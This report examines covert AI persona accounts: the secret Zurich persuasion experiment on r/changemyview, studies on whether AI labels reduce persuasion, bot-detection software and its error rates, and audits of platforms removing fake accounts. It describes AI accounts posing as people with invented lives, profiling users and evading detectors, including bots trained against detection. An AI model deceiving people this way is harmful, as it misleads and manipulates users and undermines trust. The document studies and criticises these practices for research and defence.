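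The researchers said that Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of their 34 accounts (62%), according to *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a 404 Media article reposted by Administrata. Because the total number of hidden accounts is known, 62% is a true detection rate, though only for one small operation. It doesn't show how long each account had been posting before the filters caught it. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, later said the company had not known about the experiment, so the filters probably treated the accounts as separate cases of spam. The moderators listed 13 accounts as still active when they made the experiment public, and Reddit then banned all of them.

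The claim that users failed to notice the AI accounts rests on the draft paper's report that nobody raised concerns about AI. But users who had suspicions before the moderators announced the experiment may have kept quiet because of the forum's Rule 3. In the announcement, the moderators had to explain that members could discuss these fake accounts without breaking that rule.

### The researchers' defence and the objections

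The researchers told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They had chosen a forum where people ask for arguments against their own views. In their draft, they add that most earlier studies relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed and may therefore have behaved differently.

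The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. In CMV Mod Team (2025), *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, they call the forum "a decidedly human space" and object to the profiling of users and the invented identities. They also write that the university's ethics commission had authorised values-based arguments, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. They point out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum to test how persuasive its models were. That method deceives nobody, but it can't show how a live user would have responded.

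Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers had also falsely told the model that profiled users that those users had consented.

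The university formally warned the lead researcher but judged the risks minimal and at first defended publication. The researchers then decided not to publish. The released comments are not labeled by condition, so nobody can use them to check the rates in the table.

### What concealment adds to persuasion

If people respond only to the words, learning that AI wrote a message should not change how much it persuades them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each person read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some messages had a label naming an expert AI model as the author, some had a label naming a human policy expert, and some had no label.

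On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label and by 1.04 points compared with the human label, and neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison with the human label better matches a covert account, because 31% of people who saw no label already suspected AI, while 39% assumed a human author. The results don't rule out that disclosing AI authorship reduces the effect by up to about 3 points.

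Experiments with chatbot conversations have given mixed results on whether persuasion depends on who people think they are talking to. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and it made no significant difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or an "expert". But in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot discussing COVID-19 conspiracy theories lowered belief by about 13 points when it was labelled as human and 7 when it was labelled as AI.

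Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. This may have left a more trusting group under the human label and exaggerated the difference, although the people they excluded had started with similar beliefs. People may also care more about who is speaking when the subject is health.

The largest effect of disclosure comes from a study of sales calls. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a call from a chatbot or a human worker. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

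Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was weaker among those who had used AI before, so it may have shrunk since 2019. The calls were also highly structured, unlike a conversation with a modern language model.

These results are compatible, because a label can affect whether people engage with a message without affecting how they respond once they have read it. Participants in the study by Gallegos and colleagues had to read the message, while customers in the study by Luo and colleagues could cut the conversation short. In the award experiment by Oda and colleagues, Reddit users also replied more often to the apparent person. Hiding that an account is AI may therefore help it get attention more than it helps it persuade, and attention may be enough for an operator who wants engagement.

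### Why a label can change trust but not persuasion

People often trust AI less even when its arguments persuade them just as much. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants gave commenters labeled "human" an average trust rating of 3.69, compared with 2.93 for those labeled "AI". *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI. But someone who rates an argument lower because of its source can still change their mind because of its facts.

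If a comment cites a law or a statistic, readers can check the claim or weigh it against what they already know, so they don't need to trust the author much. Boissin and colleagues think the facts and evidence were what persuaded participants in their experiment. Gallegos and colleagues also used evidence-based messages, and they expect disclosing AI authorship would matter more if the messages sounded personal.

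Testimony, unlike an evidence-based argument, depends on who is speaking. "I work at a shelter, and I have seen this happen" gives readers a reason to believe something only if the speaker exists and works at a shelter. Labelling the account as AI would remove that reason. The experiments with evidence-based messages therefore probably understate how much concealment helps AI persona accounts, which often rely on invented lives. The r/changemyview experiment couldn't test this because it had no labelled accounts.

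AI accounts that pose as people usually hide their purpose too, and a label that says only "AI" would not reveal it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label. When a notice also revealed its goal and instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Almost all participants knew the chatbot was an AI even without a label, so the experiment measured the effect of hiding its purpose, not the effect of posing as a person.

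Hiding the purpose achieves little if the subject seldom comes up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. After eight weeks, it had shifted support for one basic income policy by about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant. A single conversation devoted to persuasion shifted support by 21 points. The secretly persuasive chatbot never raised the subject with 40% of the people who had it. An AI persona account is less constrained, because it can look for people who are already discussing its subject. Even so, the success rates on r/changemyview, where everyone has asked for an argument, are probably well above what such an account would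 achieve elsewhere.

### Harms to users

Concealment can wrong people even if it leaves their opinions unchanged. Members of r/changemyview had agreed only to argue with other people under the forum's rules, and some would have refused to talk to software or take part in an experiment. Someone who replies to an apparent abuse survivor may reveal things they would never tell a machine. The researchers also profiled members from their old posts without telling them, which was a further intrusion.

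Hidden accounts also give a false impression of what other people think. Many of them together can create the synthetic consensus that Schroeder and colleagues warn of, but even one can mislead. When an AI account posing as a Black man criticises Black Lives Matter, readers get false evidence about the range of opinion among Black people, whether or not the argument is sound.

Scams depend even more on concealment. People send money to an account posing as a lonely widower because they believe he is real, and a good argument from a labelled chatbot would not replace that belief. The r/changemyview experiment offers no evidence on scams, because its accounts asked nobody for money. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that concealment can matter a great deal when money is involved, though they studied legitimate sales, not fraud.

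Hidden AI accounts may also make users trust real people less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes the "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less when they believe it is mixed with human writing. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which suspicion of AI lowered trust in profiles even though people had written all of them. Social media users now have reason for the same suspicion. For example, a real survivor of abuse who posts on r/changemyview will meet some readers who remember that an AI account made up a similar story there.

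Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether the community could still serve its mission if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people. The experiment did not measure whether trust on the forum fell.

Labels could reduce this suspicion, but they may also help AI accounts that leave them off. The LinkedIn paper cites a 2026 finding that labelling some content as AI makes people judge the unlabelled content around it as more authentic.

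### Costs to platforms

Advertisers pay to reach people, so accounts that pose as people make a platform's audience figures less reliable. Very active bots can distort post counts more than account counts. If 50 of a platform's 1,000 accounts were bots and each posted almost seven times as much as a person, as in the Notre Dame experiment, they would make up 5% of the accounts but write about 26% of the posts. The platform might have little reason to look for them until advertisers noticed that their ads were reaching fewer customers than expected.

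Hidden accounts also make work for volunteer moderators. If a moderator needed two minutes to check a comment, checking all 1,783 from the Zurich experiment would take about 59 hours. The moderators of r/changemyview also had to file an ethics complaint, correspond with the university and explain to members what had happened. They told 404 Media that they had previously helped more than a dozen research teams. Other researchers who ask openly may now find moderators less willing to help.

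Platforms can license their users' posts as training data. OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit that lets it train models on Reddit's content, according to Retraction Watch. Part of the appeal of such text is that people wrote it to one another, so it becomes less appealing to buyers if hidden AI accounts write a growing share. In the r/changemyview experiment, the researchers trained one model on comments that had won deltas, and their accounts then won 137 more. Anyone who later trained a model on winning comments from those months could be training it partly on AI text, unless they first removed comments from the accounts that the moderators had identified.

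### When the author matters

Some readers of Retraction Watch's article saw little harm in the experiment. One argued that a comment's effect comes from its words, whoever wrote them, and that everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym. This is a good defence of some of the AI comments. If one of them pointed out a real flaw in someone's reasoning, that person has no reason to take back their delta after learning that an AI wrote it, because the argument is still sound.

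But the defence covers only arguments that readers can assess for themselves. It does not cover invented experience, the impression that another person holds a view, or the loss of a choice about whom to talk to. Readers may also want to know how an argument was produced. People choose their words to persuade too, but few write 16 versions of a comment, as the researchers' software did before another model chose between them. The chosen reply may have been selected more for its skilful wording than for the strength of its case.

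Hidden AI accounts differ from pseudonyms because they invent a person rather than withhold a name. A pseudonym lets someone discuss an illness, an abusive partner or a repressive government without risking their job or safety. Readers don't know who the writer is, but they may still be hearing from someone who has lived through what they describe. The Zurich researchers wanted anonymity too. The moderators told 404 Media that they appreciated the irony, but they agreed not to reveal the lead researcher's name.

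A forum can ban undisclosed AI without asking anyone for their real name, but enforcing the ban is harder. The most direct way for account holders to prove they are people is to show their face or an identity document, and those who most need a pseudonym would be harmed most if that information leaked. Reddit has introduced its own checks. A platform that demanded proof from everyone might keep out some AI personas but also drive away people whose testimony those personas imitate.

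## How well software detects AI persona accounts

A platform that does not make every user prove they are human has to judge from an account's data whether AI is running it. Detection programs usually give each account a score and flag those above a threshold. The best programs classify about 98% of accounts correctly on published test sets, but they often do much worse on bots unlike those they were trained on. Because most accounts belong to people, even a program with a low error rate can flag more people than bots.

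### Signals that a detector can use

| Signal | What a program can measure | Effect of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Profile data | Age of the account, follower counts, wording of the biography | Biographies and pictures are easy to invent; the account's age and history are not |
| Timing | Hours of activity, gaps between posts, order of posts and replies | Little direct effect, since software still has to schedule the posts |
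| Network links | Whom the account follows and answers, and who responds | Little direct effect, though better conversation may attract real followers |
| Text | Repeated phrases, range of subjects, statistical traces of AI writing | Repetition and narrow subject matter largely disappear; fainter traces may remain |
| Coordination | Links, posting times, infrastructure or opinions that several accounts share | Wording can differ on every account; the other similarities may remain |

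An account's history is harder to fake than its text. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared the two on 2,432 Twitter accounts. It measured AUC, the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. History features, such as account age and follower counts, reached an AUC of 0.977, and text features reached 0.830. When Katyal altered the bots' posts to look more human, the AUC for text fell further, while the AUC for history barely changed.

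That comparison probably overstates how well account history separates bots from humans. The data date from around 2018, and 46% of the human accounts had a verified badge, against 1% of the bots, so many of the humans were unusually easy to recognise. Account age would also have been a poor way to detect fox8, the network that ran on ChatGPT in 2023. Yang and Menczer found that most of its accounts were more than seven years old.

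*Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that coordination is a signal because people normally behave with some individuality. Accounts that lack it may share an operator. A program can measure shared timing by dividing the number of periods when both accounts were active by the number when at least one was. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) did this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Two agents with different names were both active in 61 of the 64 ten-minute periods when at least one was, a score of 0.953. Of the 27,270 agents, 13.7% showed at least one sign of a common operator, such as shared timing or duplicate posts. These signs are not proof, since separately run agents can also follow the same schedule.

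Shared infrastructure, such as a server or a recovery email address, is stronger evidence, but usually only the platform and investigators with its data can see it. Unlikely agreement is visible in public posts. If 40 accounts with different life stories all raise the same obscure complaint on the same day, varied wording makes them only slightly less suspicious. But real campaigners also agree with one another, and thousands of strangers react to the same news within minutes.

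### Existing detectors on the fox8 accounts

In 2023, Yang and Menczer tested three detectors on fox8. They combined its 1,140 accounts with 1,140 human ones in a dataset called Fox8-23, which later studies have used heavily.

Botometer uses over 1,000 features, but it detected almost none of the fox8 accounts. Its training predated ChatGPT, and the fox8 accounts resembled human ones on most of the features it measured.

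GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, also failed. It gave near-zero probabilities of AI authorship even to tweets in which an account called itself an AI language model.

OpenAI's own classifier did somewhat better. It scored text from 0 to 100 and worked best on passages of at least 1,000 characters, far longer than a tweet. When Yang and Menczer joined each account's tweets into one text, most scored near zero. They then scored the tweets separately and averaged the results for each account. The fox8 accounts averaged 57.7 and the human accounts 48.6. The best threshold, 52.7, gave an F1 score of 0.84. F1 combines two shares, both of which should be high:

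> F1 = 2·P·R / (P + R)

P is precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots, and R is the detection rate. The figure of 0.84 is optimistic because Yang and Menczer chose the threshold on the same accounts they used to calculate the figure. That threshold also flagged 41% of the random Twitter sample, and almost all of those flags were apparently wrong. OpenAI has since withdrawn the tool as unreliable.

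Checking for coordination would have exposed the fox8 network far more easily, since its accounts linked to the same websites and replied to one another. But a detector built around those patterns might not work on any other network.

### TRACE-Bot

Detectors designed for AI persona accounts now score much higher on the same data. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, April 2026) describes one that combines profile, behaviour and text.

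TRACE-Bot first collects an account's profile, including the name, biography, location, creation date, follower counts and settings. It then writes the account's activity as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a retweet and P for a reply. An account that always posts, retweets and replies in turn would produce ORPORPORP. The program compresses this string with the method that zip files use. A repetitive string shrinks more than a varied one, so the compressed size measures how regular the account's activity is.

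To analyze the text, TRACE-Bot scores every post with two existing AI-writing detectors. It keeps the average, spread, highest and lowest scores, and the share of posts scoring above a cut-off. Wang and colleagues treat these scores as hints because such detectors make mistakes.

TRACE-Bot uses GPT-2, an early language model, to convert the words in the profile into a list of numbers, and a small neural network to process all the numerical data. It then combines the two results and passes them to a final network, which gives the probability that the account is a bot.

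Wang and colleagues used two datasets, Fox8-23 and BotSim-24, the second of which contains 1,906 bots run by language models in a simulated environment and 1,000 human accounts. They trained the program on 60% of the accounts, adjusted it with another 20% and tested it on the rest. It correctly classified 98.46% of the Fox8-23 test accounts and 97.50% of those from BotSim-24. They also compared it with 11 other detectors, five of which are in the table.

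| Detector | Main evidence | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Bot | Profile, behaviour and text | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| CACL | Links between accounts | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| BotMoE | Profile, text and links | 93.2% | 66.3% |
| LMBot | Text, with knowledge of links | 89.7% | 48.5% |
| Digital DNA | Order of posts, retweets and replies | 82.0% | 53.0% |
| BotRuler | Fixed rules, such as posting frequency | 54.2% | 50.0% |

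BotRuler had a detection rate of 99.9% on both datasets, but only because it called nearly every account a bot.

TRACE-Bot made only two fewer errors than CACL on the 456 accounts in the Fox8-23 test set, with 7 errors (98.46% accuracy) against 9 (98.03%). A different random split of the data could have reversed their order. TRACE-Bot's other published scores imply that it missed 3 of the 228 bots and wrongly flagged 4 of the 228 people. On BotSim-24, its scores fit a test of 200 bots and 200 people in which it missed 1 bot and wrongly flagged 9 people.

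### What the high scores may measure

When Wang and colleagues gave TRACE-Bot only the profile data, it scored 98.46% on Fox8-23 and 99.00% on BotSim-24, where it did better than the full program. It scored 82% and 80% with text scores alone, and 88% and 55% with the pattern of activity alone. Wang and colleagues credit the combination of signals for TRACE-Bot's performance, but these results suggest that the profile data accounts for nearly all of it.

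Profiles may be so informative because of how researchers assembled the data. The fox8 accounts come from 2023, while the human accounts in Fox8-23 come from four collections made years before ChatGPT. A program could partly separate the two groups by age, which would not help on a platform where people and bots are active at the same time. The fox8 network also focused mostly on cryptocurrency. One account that TRACE-Bot flagged with 99.5% confidence had "BTC" in its display name and a biography full of crypto hashtags. Those features help identify accounts in this network but would not help detect a persona who posts about gardening.

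Earlier datasets had the same weakness. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023) found that, on one Twitter dataset, a single yes-or-no question separated bots from people almost as well as the best programs. Similarly simple rules could identify which dataset a bot came from. High accuracy may therefore reflect how researchers collected the accounts.

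The labels are also uncertain, because Yang and Menczer could not guarantee that ChatGPT wrote everything the fox8 accounts posted. The problem is worse on a live platform, where nobody has a verified list of which accounts use AI. Yang and Menczer could not be certain whether the few suspicious accounts in their random sample used AI.

### Tests on unfamiliar accounts

Detectors often perform worse on new datasets, whose subjects, dates, platforms and bots differ from those in the training data, according to *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026). Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) measured the drop for text-only detectors in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*. One existing detector's AUC fell from 0.999 on the kind of data it was trained on to 0.620 on single posts from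 Fox8-23. Another's fell from 0.974 to 0.582.

They then trained new detectors on real posts from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages, paired with posts in which AI models imitated the same users. The training data included nothing from Twitter or fox8. On single posts from Fox8-23, the best detector reached only 0.722. When they averaged the scores of all of an account's posts, the best reached 0.989, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97. A newly opened account, however, has few posts to average.

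This is the most encouraging result for detection, because the platform and the bots were both new to the program. But it relies on fox8, and Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that those bots are old and were easy to spot, and that detectors may struggle against more advanced ones. The human posts in Fox8-23 are also years older than the bots' posts, so differences in subject or period may have helped the program here as well.

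Newer AI models may make detection harder. All nine detectors that Trokhymovych and colleagues tried did worse on text from a model with 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) than on text from one with 8 billion. Fox8-23 and BotSim-24 contain nothing from the models of 2026, so a detector's scores on them are weak evidence of how well it would detect accounts that run on those models. Operators can also deliberately deceive detectors.

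In the five-day experiment on an imitation social network, La Gatta and colleagues tested ten versions of three existing detectors, without training them on the new bots. About half of the scored accounts were bots, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The best version was right 55.8% of the time, and one version labeled every account a bot. Reports from the human participants, weighted by how reliable each person was, were right 64.5% of the time.

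These bots were hard to detect because they had been trained against a detection program, and the experiment tested their behaviour more than their writing. Training the detectors on some of the experiment's accounts helped considerably, raising one detector's F1 score from 0.559 to 0.723, but a platform can do this only after it has found some of the bots. Software and people tended to suspect different accounts, and combining their judgements worked better than using either alone.

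In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested whether coordination still reveals a campaign written by a language model. They added invented campaigns to messages from 195 public Telegram channels, so they knew which channels were fake. These broadcast channels differ from personal accounts, but the signals are similar. Programs that looked for identical text, shared links or shared timing each worked only on campaigns with that feature. A program that compared the meaning of messages, even between English and Russian, separated the fake channels from the real ones almost perfectly when the campaigns posted often.

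The program did much worse on campaigns that posted rarely. At most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious was fake. In the hardest case, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the fake channels would also have flagged about 17% of the real ones. The program wrongly flagged 30% of channels that promoted alternative views of geopolitics, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli channels, although some groups were small. Most of the wrongly flagged channels relayed the same sources, which looked like coordination. A platform that lowered its threshold to catch quiet campaigns could therefore silence some political communities far more than others.

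Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulation where a language model also wrote the posts of most of the genuine channels, and every detector failed. The simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did, so the campaign no longer stood out. Scores from simulated data such as BotSim-24 may therefore be misleading, though they could be too high rather than too low. If more people let AI write their posts, real platforms may also begin to resemble the simulation.

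### Why rare bots are hard to flag accurately

Even if a detector's error rates were the same on a live platform as in tests, many of its flags could be wrong. Suppose that 5% of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are AI personas, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of humans. It would flag 45,000 AI accounts and 19,000 people, so about 30% of its flags would be wrong.

Now suppose that only 0.5% of the accounts are AI personas. The detector flags 4,500 of them and 19,900 people, and only about 18% of its flags are right. Its error rates are the same as before, but there are fewer AI accounts to find and slightly more people to mistake for them. The general formula is:

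> share of flags that are right = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

On the Fox8-23 dataset, TRACE-Bot detected 98.7% of AI accounts and wrongly flagged about 1.8% of other accounts. At those rates, if 0.5% of all accounts were AI accounts, only about 22% of the accounts it flagged would be AI accounts.

A platform can reduce false positives by flagging only accounts with very high scores. In a hypothetical case, a higher threshold cuts the false positive rate to 0.02% but also cuts the detection rate to 40%.

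| Invented example, 1,000,000 accounts | 5% AI, lower threshold | 0.5% AI, lower threshold | 0.5% AI, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accounts flagged | 45,000 | 4,500 | 2,000 |
| AI accounts missed | 5,000 | 500 | 3,000 |
| People wrongly flagged | 19,000 | 19,900 | 199 |
| Share of flags that are right | 70% | 18% | 91% |

The higher threshold spares almost 20,000 people from being wrongly flagged but misses 60% of the AI accounts. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, write that the two kinds of error have different consequences, since missed accounts let harm spread and wrongly flagged people lose trust in the platform. If a flag leads to automatic suspension, a platform has good reason to accept missing many AI accounts. A person who loses an account may also lose contacts or income, and may appeal or complain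 publicly, while a missed AI account may go unnoticed.

OpenAI's classifier called a text possibly AI-generated only if it scored above 90. Applying that threshold to the account averages that Yang and Menczer calculated would have flagged almost none of the fox8 accounts, whose averages clustered tightly around 57.7.

Published tests are too small to show whether a detector can reach the low false positive rates that platforms need. At a rate of 0.02%, a detector wrongly flags one person in 5,000, but TRACE-Bot's test on Fox8-23 included only 228 people. A detector with ten times that error rate would probably have wrongly flagged none of them.

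A platform can use a lower threshold if people check the flagged accounts before it acts. Trokhymovych and colleagues recommend such checks and advise against using their detectors for automatic bans. In the invented example, the lower threshold flags 24,400 accounts at 0.5% prevalence, and reviewing each one for two minutes would take more than 800 hours. The reviewers would also have to recognise AI personas better than most people in experiments have. So if a platform removes few of its fake accounts, its software may have missed them or scored them too low to justify a suspension.

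## Independent tests of whether platforms remove fake accounts

Outsiders can check whether accounts they know to be fake are still online, though they cannot see how a platform's software scores accounts. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame tried this in 2024 with one bot on eight platforms. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research organisation in Riga, has done it repeatedly since 2019 by paying for fake likes and comments and tracking the accounts that deliver them. In its autumn 2025 test, the share of these accounts gone after five weeks ranged from 4% on TikTok to 96% on VKontakte.

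### The Notre Dame audit of 2024

*Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) compared the rules of eight platforms with what happened when a bot tried to post there. The bot controlled an ordinary web browser, so it did not need the platforms' APIs. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o for text and DALL·E 3 for pictures. The researchers created the accounts by hand, and the bot then posted the word "test". On TikTok, it uploaded a video of a realistic coastal scene, with "test" as the caption and no AI label.

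| Platform | Main rule in 2024 | Obstacles, apart from an email check |
|---|---|---|
| X | Bots allowed, but only through the API | None |
| Reddit | Most rules on bots left to each subreddit | None |
| Mastodon | Bots must identify themselves and their owner; the server used also required disclosure of AI | None |
| LinkedIn | No bots or other automation | Extra questions about work or study |
| Facebook | No accounts created or used by scripts or other inauthentic means | A CAPTCHA and three suspensions |
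| Instagram | As on Facebook | Three suspensions |
| Threads | As on Facebook | Access lost with each suspended Instagram account, then a phone check |
| TikTok | No bots; realistic AI content needs a label | More CAPTCHAs than on any other platform |

The bot eventually posted on all eight platforms. Radivojevic and colleagues checked the posts regularly from 10 June to 31 July 2024, and no platform flagged or removed any of them.

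The researchers conclude that every platform failed to detect the bot. That is too harsh on Facebook and Instagram, which each suspended the bot as a fake account three times before a fourth attempt succeeded. On Reddit, the bot posted only in a private subreddit that the researchers had created, and broke no rule there. X, Mastodon, LinkedIn and TikTok did miss a breach of their rules.

The audit by Radivojevic and colleagues had only one surviving account per platform, which is too few to estimate a removal rate. If a platform removed half of all such accounts, a single one would still survive half the time. The audit also could not show whether platforms recognise AI writing because, as Radivojevic and colleagues acknowledge, the bot's post, the word "test", looks the same whether a person or GPT-4o wrote it. For ethical reasons, the bot never replied to or liked other posts. The audit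 is now mainly a historical record that a quiet automated account could post on all eight platforms in 2024.

### The NATO centre's test of 2025

The centre buys likes, comments, shares and views from online shops. Most of the accounts that deliver these orders are fake, so each delivery gives the researchers a list of accounts to track. They buy engagement only for non-political posts on their own accounts, to avoid disturbing real conversations.

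Between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought engagement from ten sellers for 126 posts on seven platforms. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, and identified 30,011 accounts behind them. Five weeks after the purchase, they checked which accounts were still available.

In earlier rounds, researchers tracked fewer accounts and checked them after four weeks. Bay and Fredheim (2022), in *Social Media Manipulation 2021/2022*, tracked 9,846 accounts. Fredheim, Bay and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media Manipulation 2022/2023*, tracked 6,564, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tracked 6,632 in the 2024 round. The table gives the share of accounts that were gone. The last two rows are simple averages calculated from the rows above.

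| Platform | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71% | 50% | 2% | 96% |
| X (earlier Twitter) | 55% | 26% | 50% | 82% |
| YouTube | 0% | 0% | 2% | 55% |
| Bluesky | – | – | – | 55% |
| Facebook | 4% | 1% | 25% | 39% |
| Instagram | 7% | 6% | 10% | 22% |
| TikTok | 2% | 12% | 3% | 4% |
| All platforms tested | 23% | 16% | 15% | 50% |
| Without VKontakte and Bluesky | 14% | 9% | 18% | 40% |

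The summary of the 2025 results says that X removed about half of the fake accounts, but the detailed results give 82%. X's result in 2024 was half, so the summary may repeat that figure.

### How much removal has improved

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, the highest figure in the series. They obtained it by adding the seven rates and dividing by seven:

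> (96 + 82 + 55 + 55 + 39 + 22 + 4) / 7 = 50.4

This figure gives every platform equal weight, however many of the accounts it hosted, so it does not mean that half of the 30,011 accounts were gone. If half of all the accounts had been on TikTok and the rest spread evenly over the other six platforms, only about 31% of the total would have been gone.

The average also depends heavily on VKontakte, since the other six platforms average 42.8%. VKontakte's rate fell from 71% to 2% over three rounds and then jumped to 96%. The researchers could not establish why, but they suggest that the jump may fit wider efforts to strengthen digital control. VKontakte's jump is not evidence that the platforms most people in Europe and America use have improved.

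For comparison, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues put the earlier average removal rates at 20% in 2021, 14% in 2022 and 13% in 2024, lower than the 25%, 16% and 15% in the original reports. Adding the rates of the six platforms tested in those years and dividing by seven, as if Bluesky had taken part and removed nothing, gives the lower figures. Dividing by six gives 23%, 16% and 15%. This possible mistake makes the improvement look slightly larger than it was.

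A fairer comparison uses the five platforms in the table's last row, whose combined figure rose from 18% in 2024 to 40% in 2025. YouTube's increase from 2% to 55% accounts for almost half of that rise and X's increase for much of the rest, while TikTok's figure hardly changed.

Part of the rise comes from the extra week. Bay and Fredheim described removal with a half-life, the time it takes for half of the fake accounts to go. If a platform removes accounts at a steady pace, then:

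> share removed after t days = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the half-life in days. In 2021 it was 25 days on Twitter and 437 on Facebook. In 2025, X removed 82% of the accounts within 35 days, which implies a half-life of about 14 days, and TikTok removed 4%, which implies almost 600. The formula gives an average of about 35% removed after four weeks across all five platforms, still nearly twice the 2024 figure. It assumes that platforms remove accounts at a steady pace, which is only an approximation. In 2021, VKontakte removed many accounts quickly and few after that.

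The choice of sellers could affect the removal rate more than the extra week does. The researchers used three Russian sellers in 2021, six from four countries in 2024 and ten from a wider range of countries in 2025. If the new sellers used cruder accounts, the removal rate would rise even without any improvement by the platforms. The results do not distinguish a change in sellers from better enforcement, although a change as large as YouTube's probably reflects something YouTube did.

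### Likes and comments that outlast the accounts

Removing a fake account does not always remove the likes and comments it left, so the researchers also measured how much of the purchased engagement was still visible after four weeks.

| Platform | Still visible in 2024 | Still visible in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | 79% | 56% |
| TikTok | 100% | 68% or 83% |
| VKontakte | 99% | 70% |
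| Facebook | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 99% | 84% |
| Bluesky | – | 100% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give two figures for TikTok in 2025, 68.13% in their table and 83.13% in their text. One is presumably a typing error. By either figure, TikTok removed more than in 2024, when 99.85% remained.

On the six platforms tested in both years, the average share of the researchers' purchases that remained after a month fell from 89% to 67% or 69%, depending on which TikTok figure is right. Most purchases still remained on every platform except X.

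Platforms that removed more fake accounts did not always remove more fake engagement. VKontakte removed 96% of the accounts but left 70% of the engagement in place. Bluesky removed 55% of the accounts and none of the engagement. TikTok removed hardly any accounts but removed between 17% and 32% of the engagement, so it seems to cancel fake likes and views without closing the accounts behind them.

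Whether it matters more to remove fake engagement or to close the accounts behind it depends on the harm. Someone who sees that 5,000 people liked a post is misled by the number, even if all of those accounts have since been removed. Bay and Fredheim criticized VKontakte for this because it changes the profile picture beside a removed user's comment but leaves the comment up. A reader who scrolls past sees only the inflated count. Closing the account matters more when it argues with people over several months, because that also prevents further replies.

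Results for ordinary posts do not carry over to adverts either. In a separate test, the researchers ran adverts on five platforms and ordered fake comments on them. After 72 hours, none of the comments had appeared on TikTok, which had been the worst of the seven platforms at removing fake accounts. Fewer than 1% had appeared on Facebook, 21% on YouTube and about 25% on X. On Instagram, more than three times as many comments appeared as the researchers had paid for.

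### What happens after a report

Five weeks after the purchase, the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts to each platform, as an ordinary user might. Within five days, Facebook had removed almost a quarter of those reported to it, the largest share of any platform, followed by Bluesky. X had removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%.

The last two figures look worse than they are because X and VKontakte had already removed most of the fake accounts. The researchers could report only those that the platforms had missed or chosen to leave up, so a low response to reports is compatible with good automatic detection.

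Even so, the response was mostly better than before. In 2022, Fredheim and colleagues reported 150 accounts on each platform. Facebook removed 3% of them within five days, and Instagram, YouTube and Twitter removed none. The platforms explained that they tend to wait until enough people have complained about an account. This protects real users from malicious complaints, but a fake account that annoys only one person at a time may never draw enough complaints.

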